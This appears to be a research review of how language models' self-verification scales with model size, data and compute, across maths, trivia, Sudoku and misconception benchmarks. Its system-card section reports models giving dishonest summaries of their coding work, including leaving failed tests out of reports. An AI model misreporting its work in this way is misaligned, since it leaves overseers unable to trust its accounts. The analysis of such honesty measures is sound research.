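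The phrase search is a crude test of this idea. It counts an output as containing a check if any of 17 phrases, including "wait", "mistake", "that's not" and "that doesn't", appears anywhere in it, so a remark about "a number that doesn't divide 12" would count. Reasoning models also write long outputs, which have more chances to match. The search misses unannounced checks, such as when a model puts its solution back into the equation without saying so. These errors are unlikely to account for the whole difference between 2% and 96%, but a match shows only that a model wrote the words of a check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites analyses in which most of these apparent checks had little effect on the final answer. If that is typical, most mistakes should remain for a separate check to find.

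*Self-Verified Distillation* shows that Qwen3 models can still benefit from a separate check if it is thorough enough. For each competition problem, a model wrote up to eight solutions and checked each in three ways. It inferred the question from the solution and compared it with the real one, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the answer was correct. A solution had to pass every check five times. On AIME 2026, this raised the 4B model's accuracy from 59.3% to 68.0% and the 8B model's from 62.0% to 67.7%. The 0.6B model gained only one point, from 9.7%. On a second competition, the gains were 6.0, 4.7 and 2.6 points.

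The procedure can take 168 calls to the model for one problem, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a single extra verdict adds little. But it shows that separate checking can still help a model that already checks while it solves. The four model families that Lu and colleagues compared also differ in accuracy, data and training methods, any of which might explain the difference in gain. A cleaner test would be to prevent a model from checking while it solves and measure whether the gain from a separate check returns.

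### Training models to check

Post-training can improve checking without more pretraining. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes on about 17,000 maths problems. One version of each model was rewarded for solving the problems, and another only for judging its own solutions. The judging exercises had as many right solutions as wrong ones, so a model couldn't do well by approving everything. The table shows how often each version correctly judged solutions from a DeepSeek model after training.

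| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

After being trained to check answers, the 1.5B model did better at checking than the 3B model without this training, and nearly as well as the 7B model without it. The difference between the smallest and largest models shrank from 19 points to 7. Comparing only the trained models would therefore show a much weaker trend with size, even though their pretraining hadn't changed. Training models to solve problems had no consistent effect on how well they checked answers.

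The 1.5B model began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its large improvement may come from learning to stop favouring one verdict rather than from better judgement. The practical benefit was also small when the model chose its answers by combining a majority vote with its own checks. Before it was trained to check, adding the checks to the vote changed accuracy on four sets of maths problems by between −3.6 and +0.2 points. After training, the changes ranged from 0 to +3.4 points, and the largest probably amounts to one more problem solved out of 30.

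Training to check also shortened the solutions. The 7B model trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve and was almost as accurate (38.4% against 38.9%). The researchers think it did fewer useless checks. If so, counting phrases such as "wait" could make the worse checker look more careful.

### Self-training at different sizes

*Self-Verified Distillation* also trained the three Qwen3 models on their own solutions that passed the three-part check. The table gives the average gain on two tests per subject, first in percentage points and then as a share of the largest possible gain.

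| Model | Maths | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.2, 3% | 4.4, 5% | 2.1, 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.4, 16% | 5.6, 8% | 4.2, 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.6, 10% | 2.7, 4% | 5.0, 8% |

The gains grow from 0.6B to 4B in every subject, but from 4B to 8B they grow only in coding. They still don't rise steadily with model size when divided by the room for improvement, so the absolute scale doesn't explain the pattern. Size also doesn't reliably predict ability here, since the 4B model started with higher coding scores than the 8B model.

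The quality of the check also mattered. In maths, the 4B model gained 8.4 points with the three-part check and 4.9 with a single prompt asking whether each solution was correct. In coding, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* also trained each model on the true answers, which makes comparing sizes fairer. It took post-trained Gemma 3 models, trained them on puzzles about two or three people who are each a liar or a truth-teller, and then tested them on puzzles with up to eight people. The table shows their accuracy before training and after three kinds of training. For training on the model's own verdicts, it shows the best result from four cut-offs.

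| Model | Before | Own verdicts | Own feedback and revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 4B model gained the most in absolute terms. But with feedback and revision, the three models, from smallest to largest, achieved 0%, 72% and 87% of the improvement they got from the true answers. With only their own verdicts, they achieved 13%, 62% and 59%. Larger models seem to make better use of their own feedback, but not clearly of their verdicts alone. The difference between 72% and 87% is uncertain because the 12B model had only 6 points to gain and its result after revision varied by about a point between runs. Revision also tests whether a model can correct the mistakes it finds.

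The researchers suggest that a model must solve about 30% of the puzzles at the start before its judgments of its own answers help. The starting accuracies were 8%, 31% and 48%, so the minimum could be anywhere between 8% and 31%. This minimum also can't apply to every task and method, since Qwen3 0.6B started at about 8% in maths and still improved.

### Honesty tests in system cards

Developers test their strongest models before release and publish the results in system cards, including some tests of how a model reports on its own work. The company Digital Applied (2026) analysed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

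This is a large improvement in reporting, but a model could become much more honest about its results without getting any better at judging them. It may detect that a test failed and leave that out of the summary, or it may report success on faulty code because it missed the fault, and only the second is a failure of self-checking.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. The card counts calibration as part of honesty, along with truthfulness and not deceiving people, so the overall results don't show how much calibration improved. Both comparisons are also between a new model and older ones with different pretraining and post-training, so neither can show which of the two caused the difference.

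## On which tasks do larger models not get better at checking themselves?

Factual recall is the clearest case. In six families of base models, no model of any size gained as much as one percentage point by checking its answers to trivia questions. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, by contrast, three of the largest models gained from checking, while the others gained little or nothing. The result for common misconceptions is less certain because it depends on how researchers word the check.

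### Trivia questions

Song and colleagues gave their base models 3,610 factual questions with short answers from the Natural Questions dataset. An answer counted as right if it appeared on a list of accepted answers. The researchers used the single-token check and again kept the top-scoring fifth of the answers. The table compares the gaps, in percentage points, with those from the same check on GSM8K.

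| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.06 | 26.2% | 3.39 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 | 48.8% | 5.27 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 | 76.4% | 4.66 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 | 81.7% | 2.38 |

Accuracy on trivia rises sixfold with model size, but the gap stays close to zero. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this, because the 72B model was 59 points short of a perfect score on trivia and only 18 points short on GSM8K. It gained 0.5% of the possible improvement on trivia and 13% on GSM8K.

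The other families did no better. Checking made the answers of all seven Qwen-1.5 models slightly worse, by up to 2 points at 14B. For Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5, the gaps were between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

Song and colleagues had expected this. They argue that a model can state a fact only if it learned the fact in training, and that checking the answer draws on the same knowledge. A solution to a word problem contains steps, so a checker can redo a multiplication and find a mistake, but a trivia answer such as "1969" has no steps to check.

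Only the single-token check was tested here, and it was also unstable on maths, so a check with written reasoning might have found more. The check's format probably doesn't fully explain the Qwen-2 results, because the same check helped all four of those models on GSM8K. The format is harder to rule out as the explanation for Qwen-1.5, because the 14B and 32B models also lost accuracy on GSM8K with this check.

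### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

There may also have been few questions on which the filter could help. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They used three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, and the researchers set aside about 8% of questions because every answer was right. Filtering can't help with either group. The same limit applies to Natural Questions, though it may contain fewer obscure facts.

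On the questions with both right and wrong answers, the models' activations contained more information about which answers were right than their outputs did. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's activations, using about 2,000 other questions with graded answers. In all three models, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than P(True) or the probability of the answer did. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy by a relative 12% over greedy decoding, which would take a model from 25% to 28%, for example.

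The probe compared answers to the same question, so it can't have succeeded just by recognising hard questions. This is some evidence that checking a fact can sometimes help. But the probe learned from graded answers to the same four kinds of question, and a model checking itself doesn't have those grades. The three models are also too close in size to show whether larger models hold more of this hidden information.

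*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, 13 in all, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and distinguished between storing a fact and recalling it. A model counted as storing a fact if it could supply it after reading the article up to that point. To count as recalling the fact, it had to answer four separate questions about it, each correctly more than half the time. This is a strict standard, because failing one question was enough to fail the test. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they couldn't recall 25–33%. Larger models stored more facts but didn't necessarily recall a larger share of what they stored.

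The results for reversed questions show that recognising a fact can be easier than stating it. If an article says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and a reversed one is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" Models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, except when they chose from a list of options. However, the list always contained the right answer, whereas a model checking its own answers has the right one available only if it has already produced it.

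### Recognising invented facts before stating them

*The Future of Facts* examines how this difference arises in training. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, invented 150 facts (for example, that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease) and wrote ten training sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight post-trained models on these sentences, a smaller one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families. Because the facts were new, the researchers knew exactly how often each model had seen them. They tested whether the models could state each fact, accept a true statement of it and reject a false one.

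All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. The researchers describe three stages of exposure:

1. With too little exposure, a model can neither state a fact nor verify it.
2. With more exposure, it can verify the fact but not state it.
3. With enough exposure, it can do both.

The larger models generally moved through these stages faster. The smallest Phi-4 model never fully reached the third.

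When the researchers continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts. Their ability to verify these facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in the larger models. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones, without indicating that the old answers were wrong. The models switched to stating the new answers, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the old and the new ones.

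The rejection test may have been easy. The paper's appendix describes false statements that pair an invented drug with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could reject these because of what it knows about malaria, and accept the true statements because their two invented names seem familiar together. Familiarity would help a model much less when it has to choose between its own plausible answers. In the updating experiment, for example, both answers were familiar and the models accepted both.

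### Commercial models and real facts

The researchers couldn't control what commercial models were trained on, so they chose facts that receive different amounts of coverage: S&P 500 closing values, NBA scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The results matched the three stages. Models could usually both state and verify recent, widely covered facts, but they never fully reached the stage of doing both for the lottery numbers.

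The table gives averages over the three topics at low reasoning effort. The last column is the share of true statements accepted minus the share of false statements accepted.

| Model | Facts stated correctly | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −0.22 |
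| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 0.34 |

Verification improves with size in both families, though only slightly between the two larger Gemini models. *The Future of Facts* also reports that models are much better at verifying facts than at stating them. The largest GPT-5.4 has a balanced accuracy of 73% when verifying facts and states 45% of them correctly, a gap of 28 points. The two scores are not directly comparable, because guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% in verification but almost never produces a correct lottery result. A model that guessed on both tasks would therefore show a gap of about 50 points.

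A simple calculation removes this advantage. Suppose a model can state a share s of the facts and always judges statements about those facts correctly. For all other statements, it guesses, accepting a share g of them whether they are true or false. It then accepts

t = s + (1 − s)g

of the true statements and

f = (1 − s)g

of the false ones, so t − f = s. If models could verify only the facts they could also state, the last column of the table would equal the first. Apart from GPT-5.4 nano, which did worse than guessing, the two columns differ by at most 5 points. On average, then, these models verified facts about as well as they would if checking required the same knowledge as answering. This supports the reason that Song and colleagues gave.

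The averages don't show that a model could recognise some facts it could not state. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and only 12% of false ones, a difference of 68 percentage points. These games seem to be in the second stage.

### Why a model can verify facts and still gain nothing

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because *The Future of Facts* supplied the statements to be judged, whereas Song and colleagues measured the gain from filtering a model's own answers.

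Suppose a model always states 40 out of 100 facts correctly, can recognise another 20 but never produces them, and can do neither for the remaining 40. If it is shown one true and one false statement about each fact, it classifies 60 pairs correctly and guesses on the other 40, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. But when it samples its own answers, every sample is right on 40 questions and wrong on the other 60, so filtering the samples gains nothing.

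A larger model might state 60 facts, recognise 20 more and only guess at the last 20. Its balanced accuracy would rise to 90%, but its gain from filtering would still be zero. It could instead use its check to reject its wrong answers on the 20 facts it only recognises, then look those facts up or decline to answer. P(True) could therefore improve with model size on trivia, as Kadavath and colleagues found it did on most of their tasks, while the generation–verification gap stays flat.

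The appendix to *The Future of Facts* suggests instead that the models in the earlier study had already reached the third stage on Natural Questions. That can't be true of most questions, because even Qwen-2 72B correctly answered only 41% of them, and the smallest model only 6.5%. A mixture of well-learned and unknown facts fits the data better. So does the explanation that the right answers to recognised facts seldom appeared among the samples.

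A model's own mistakes are also probably harder for it to reject than most false statements that researchers supply. *The Future of Facts* tested this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, by asking models to reject the wrong song for a given week and chart position. Models failed more often when the wrong song had held the same position in a nearby week than when it was a random song from the top ten, and the effect was strongest for songs from one week before or after. A model that misremembers the chart will probably name a song from a nearby week, and will then have trouble rejecting it.

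### Sudoku

In a 4-by-4 Sudoku, the player fills a grid so that every row, column and 2-by-2 quadrant contains the numbers 1 to 4. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles with one solution each, and had the models write out their reasoning when solving and when checking. Few models gained from checking, although the researchers had expected it to be much easier than solving.

The last column of the table is an estimate from the published averages. It shows how many times as often a model accepted right solutions as wrong ones. With a for accuracy before the check and k for accuracy after it, the estimate is

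t/f = [k/(1 − k)] / [a/(1 − a)].

A value of 1 means that the verdicts contain no information about which solutions are right.

| Model | Accuracy before checking | Accuracy after checking | Estimated t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 25.8% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 |
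| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.6 |

Qwen-2 72B gained 17 points, which nearly tripled its accuracy and far exceeded any gain on GSM8K. Its post-trained version gained even more, rising from 8% to 31%, while the post-trained 7B model gained almost nothing. Llama-3.1 70B solved fewer puzzles than Qwen-2 7B and still gained 5.5 points, so low accuracy doesn't explain the failures.

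The expectation that checking would be easy comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. As Sudoku grids get larger, the work of solving them grows extremely fast with every known method, while the work of checking a solution grows slowly. But we can infer little from this about a 4-by-4 grid, because there are only 288 ways to fill one correctly and a computer could try them all in an instant. We also can't infer which steps are difficult for a language model.

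In the worked example that Song and colleagues put in the prompt, the check takes 19 steps. The checker compares seven given digits with the solution, then looks for repeats in four rows, four columns and four quadrants. The grid appears as lines of text, so the digits in a column are never next to each other. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes all 19 without a mistake 83% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 38%.

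But even a checker that occasionally slips should reject wrong solutions more often than right ones, because a wrong solution usually breaks several rules at once. A ratio near 1 suggests that the smaller models wrote out the steps without comparing the digits. Yin found the same thing when models followed a procedure for checking short reports.

Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many examples of checking maths in pretraining but few of checking Sudoku. If so, the smaller models may have lacked the reasoning ability to apply an unfamiliar procedure, even with instructions. Skill at checking doesn't necessarily transfer between tasks, just as the calibration of P(IK) didn't transfer well from trivia to arithmetic.

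Checking on this task seems to improve once models pass a threshold of compute, but the evidence doesn't show where the threshold is or how sharp it is. Song and colleagues tested no Qwen-2 model between 7B and 72B, which differ tenfold in compute. Llama-3 70B used about twice as much compute as Qwen-2 72B, yet checking halved its accuracy. This single result could be noise, because a model that always solved the same five puzzles and no others would have an accuracy of 1.7%. If the result is real, the compute needed differs between model families.

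### Common misconceptions

A model can also fail to catch a mistake because the mistake is common in its training text. Phalod compared P(True) in five small models on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions, and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Phalod worded the check in two ways, asking the model either whether the answer was correct or to audit the answer. The table gives AUROC values. The last two columns are for confidence measures based on the probability of the chosen option, either averaged over its tokens or for the option as a whole.

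| Model | ARC, P(True) | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, P(True), audit wording | TruthfulQA, average probability | TruthfulQA, total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

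The three models that checked themselves well on ARC-Challenge did much worse on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama did worse than guessing, giving wrong answers a higher P(True) than right ones almost two times in three. One explanation is that models treat familiar statements as true, and popular misconceptions sound familiar. This bias would lead a model both to give a wrong answer and to rate it as correct.

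It is less clear whether the trend with size is weaker on TruthfulQA. With the default wording, going from Qwen2.5 1.5B to 7B raises AUROC by 0.12 on both TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge. With the audit wording, the increase is 0.11 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.05 on TruthfulQA, because this wording raises the smaller model's AUROC there. The larger model's AUROC is almost the same with either wording, and this lower sensitivity to wording is a different kind of improvement.

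The comparison with simple probabilities matters more in practice. On TruthfulQA, P(True) in the 7B model beat the average probability by 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.13) but did worse than the total probability. A user who tolerates errors in 20% of accepted answers can accept 35% of the 7B model's answers using the total probability, but less than 1% using P(True). On ARC-Challenge, the user can accept about two-thirds with either measure. The total probability sometimes picks a different option, so the two measures are not tested on exactly the same mistakes. Phalod also warns that the two sets of questions differ in many ways, so the contrast can't be attributed to misconceptions alone.

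### What predicts the failures?

Lu and colleagues tested post-trained models on nine tasks. Checking was more accurate relative to solving, and raised accuracy more, on GSM8K, the AIME competition, Sudoku and 3-SAT. It helped less on two sets of MMLU exam questions, CSQA (common sense), GPQA (graduate-level science) and matrix multiplication. They conclude that mathematical and logical tasks are easier to verify than tasks that depend on knowledge.

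The groups differ in format as well as subject matter. All four knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and none of the other five tasks is. With four options, a model can pick the right one by luck or for a bad reason, so the soundness of its reasoning is a less reliable guide to whether the answer is right. The results also average over checkers of all sizes, so they show on which tasks checking helps, but not on which tasks larger models check better.

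Sudoku is in the more verifiable group here, even though most of the base models tested earlier couldn't check it. This study used different puzzles, 9-by-9 grids with only 12 empty cells. Its models had also gone through post-training and could write up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 in the earlier study. This is further evidence that models can overcome their failure on Sudoku.

Accuracy is a poor predictor of which tasks will benefit from self-checking. Lu and colleagues found essentially no correlation between accuracy and gain across tasks. Among the base models, Qwen-2 72B got 41% of the trivia questions right and gained 0.3 points from self-checking, while Qwen-2 1.5B got 49% of GSM8K right and gained 5.3 points from the same check. Complexity theory doesn't predict the results well either. A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find, yet models that gained on word problems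 gained nothing on Sudoku.

A better predictor of improvement is whether the question and answer together contain enough information to reveal a mistake. A model can find errors in a Sudoku grid or a written solution to a word problem from the text alone, provided that it can carry out the check. To check a name or a date, it has to rely on the same memory that produced the answer, and that memory is wrong if the model has learned a misconception.

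A matrix multiplication problem gives the model all the information it needs to check its answer, but checking takes nearly as much work as the original calculation, so the model has nearly as many chances to make a mistake. Each of the 16 numbers in a 4-by-4 product takes four multiplications, and the obvious way to check the product is to do all 64 again. A known shortcut multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers, but at this size it still takes 48 multiplications.

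## Is pretraining compute the cause, or something that grows with it?

Model size fits the published trends about as well as pretraining compute does, because the models within each family differ mainly in size. The studies of self-verification all compared finished models instead of training models specifically to vary one thing at a time. A model trained with more compute usually has more parameters. If it is also newer, it was probably trained on more and better-chosen text, including more worked and graded mathematics.

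### Parameters or tokens?

Kadavath and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens and found that the larger ones judged answers better. Their result doesn't show how training a model of a given size on more text would affect this ability.

The families that Song and colleagues tested have almost the same limitation. Dividing each model's compute by six times its parameter count gives its number of training tokens: 2 trillion for every Llama-2 model, 15 trillion for both Llama-3 models, and 2.3 to 4 trillion for the Qwen-1.5 models. From the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to the largest, the parameter count grows 144-fold, while the number of tokens grows by only about a quarter. A result that forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute would therefore form a nearly as straight line against the logarithm of parameter count.

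If compute itself were the cause, using it to train on more tokens should improve self-checking as much as using it to train a larger model. The closest available test compares models of similar size from successive families. The table gives their relative gaps on GSM8K, measured with the reasoned score.

| Models compared | Training tokens (trillions) | Growth in compute | Relative gap, cut-off 8 | Relative gap, cut-off 9 |
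|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B | 2, 15 | × 8.6 | 0.4%, 6.2% | 0.4%, 6.7% |
| Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 70B | 2, 15 | × 7.5 | 12.2%, 13.2% | 12.1%, 13.7% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B, Qwen-2 7B | 4, 7 | × 1.8 | 5.5%, 13.7% | −0.4%, 14.3% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B, Qwen-2 72B | 3, 7 | × 2.3 | 15.0%, 14.3% | 17.0%, 19.9% |

At 7 or 8 billion parameters, the newer models gain far more from checking than the older ones. At 70 billion parameters and a cut-off of 8, the newer models' extra training tokens make little difference. Going from Llama-2 70B to Llama-3 70B adds 1.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, while going from 8B to 70B within Llama-3 adds 7.5.

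Size also seems to matter more than the number of training tokens among the three models compared earlier, which used nearly equal compute. The relative gap rises from Llama-3 8B to Qwen-1.5 32B to Llama-2 70B, although the smallest was trained on over seven times as many tokens as the largest. Qwen-2 7B is a clear exception. It is half the size of Qwen-1.5 14B and used slightly less compute, but its relative gap is 13.7%, compared with 8.0% for the larger model. The models in all these comparisons also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of the number of tokens. They do show that compute alone isn't enough to predict how much a model gains from checking.

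There is a cleaner test for solving problems, as opposed to checking them. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* used Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted the share of maths problems they solved to

−log(share solved) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ,

where N is parameters, D is tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. This law described the full range of models more closely than one based on compute alone, though it predicted the largest model's results about equally well. The paper also proves that the compute law follows from this one if developers always divide their compute between size and tokens in the best proportion. In practice, they often train a model on far more text than that, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

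### Other things that could produce the trend

Models in a family usually train on much the same mixture of text, so the data can explain a rise in self-checking ability within a family only if larger models learn more from it or were given more of it. Data may, however, explain much of the difference between families.

Models with more compute may check their answers better because the tested facts appeared more often in their training text. If so, checking should improve with the number of training tokens, and only for facts that the extra text repeats. Kadavath and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so this could explain their results only if larger models retain more of their training text. *The Future of Facts* found that they generally do. But on trivia questions, filtering gained almost nothing at any size, so better retention of facts is a poor explanation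 for the rise on word problems.

Benchmark questions may also have leaked into the training data. A model that has partly memorised the answer to a GSM8K problem could reject any solution ending in a different number without following the reasoning. If larger models memorise more, a leak could make checking scores rise with model size even when every model was trained on the same text. A rise caused this way should disappear on new questions.

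The leak would have to be partial, since a model that always recalls the right answer makes no mistakes for its check to remove. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K, between 12% and 48%, is consistent with a partial leak. Evidence from new questions is limited. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, checking raised the accuracy of all three Qwen3 models tested on AIME 2026, a competition held after Alibaba released the models. So the benefit of checking doesn't depend on having seen the questions. However, these are post-trained models that used a very elaborate check, and the 8B model gained less than the 4B.

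A third possibility is that models check better when their training data contain more examples of checking. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw mathematics being checked in pretraining. Some developers now also put instructions and reasoning traces into base training, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. If these examples help, newer families should check better than older ones with the same compute, and the older Pythia family fits this prediction. Song and colleagues found no gain from checking in Pythia, whose largest model was trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Qwen-1.5 1.8B used not much more and has a relative gap of 3.1%. Examples of checking could explain the difference, but so could anything else that improved between the two families.

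Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much compute better data is worth for general ability, but they didn't test self-checking. They trained small models with combinations of the public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the improvement in data was worth 12 times as much compute and the improvement in design 3.7 times. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44 times as much compute, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. The pretraining compute of the whole Qwen-1.5 family spans only 2.3 orders of magnitude. Patel and Han used fairly easy benchmarks, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. That would fit the small differences between the 70B models in the table.

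Finally, small models may score near zero because they can't follow the instructions for checking. The results for Qwen-2 0.5B partly support this. Its accuracy rose by 3.4 points with the single-token check, which requires only one word, but by only 0.2 with the reasoned yes or no and 0.6 with the reasoned score. Some of that difference comes from the single-token filter being much stricter. Still, the model evidently had information about which answers were right that its written checks didn't use. Better instruction following is less likely to explain the improvement among larger models. Kadavath and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict after worked examples, which is an easy format to follow, and their AUROC results still generally improved up to 52 billion parameters.

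### How certain are the slopes?

If small models score zero for a reason unrelated to judgement, including them makes a fitted line too steep. The table below gives the slope of a line fitted to each family's relative gaps on GSM8K, first with all the models and then without the smallest, in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Song and colleagues gave no uncertainty for their trends, so the intervals are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their published gaps and the compute estimates.

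| Family and cut-off | Models | Slope | 95% interval | Slope without the smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 8 | 7 | 5.3 | 2.5 to 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-1.5, 9 | 7 | 5.6 | −0.1 to 11.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-2, 8 | 4 | 5.4 | −7.2 to 18.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-2, 9 | 4 | 8.2 | −1.8 to 18.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2, 8 | 3 | 12.3 | −12.0 to 36.7 | 14.3 |

The smallest model hardly affects the slope for Qwen-1.5, but it accounts for more than half of the slope for Qwen-2 at cut-off 8. Only one of the five intervals excludes zero. Llama-2's interval is so wide because the family has only three models, and fitting a line's two parameters to three points leaves almost no information about how far the points scatter. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 have two models each. A line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit gives no estimate of the slope's uncertainty.

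*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* warns that the three to five sizes in a typical open model family are too few for reliable predictions. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) interpret a slope only if its sign passes a bootstrap test, which refits the line to many random resamples of the data. A similar test would have excluded most of the slopes in the table.

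The direction of the trend is far more certain, because with a cut-off of 8 the largest model came first and the smallest came last in all six families. A family of seven models has 7 × 6 = 42 equally likely ways to fill those two places if size makes no difference. Multiplying over the six families gives odds of

1 / (42 × 12 × 6 × 6 × 2 × 2) ≈ 1 in 73,000.

The real odds are less extreme, because all the families answered the same questions and the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results. Even so, chance is a very poor explanation for the rise.

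Researchers could easily avoid choosing the cut-off on the same questions they report results for by choosing it on half of the questions and reporting the gap on the other half. Using a single check per answer probably matters less because each model checked many answers, although all of those answers were to the same 1,320 questions.

### Compute or loss on the horizontal axis?

If data and design can be worth as much as a 44-fold increase in compute, a better horizontal axis might show how well pretraining worked. The usual measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token of a text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms:

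loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for using loss to compare developers' models and publishes OpenAI's own record of loss for 13 models, measured on code from its codebase. The evaluators Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct next token therefore rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

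Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should produce a slowing decline, the opposite of what the published chart shows. Either OpenAI's compute jumped or the company began to use it much more efficiently. The chart can't show which, because its horizontal axis is the date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOPs on that axis.

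In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) offers an explanation that involves both compute and efficiency. According to this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing capacity at about the same time. Compute remains a reasonable axis to the extent that the gains came from using more of it. But if efficiency also improved, a graph against FLOPs would place the newest models too far to the left, and their self-checking would look better than their compute predicts.

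The acceleration may also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Splitting the same text into fewer, longer tokens changes the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Held and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring loss per byte of text.

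There is some evidence that a measure like loss predicts problem-solving better than compute does. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* also fits a law that predicts Pythia's results from the probability each model gave to correct reference solutions. This law's constants stayed stable even when fitted only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. For the compute law, stable constants required models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the largest model's compute. The two laws' forecasts for the largest model were comparable, so the advantage of using probability is stability more than accuracy.

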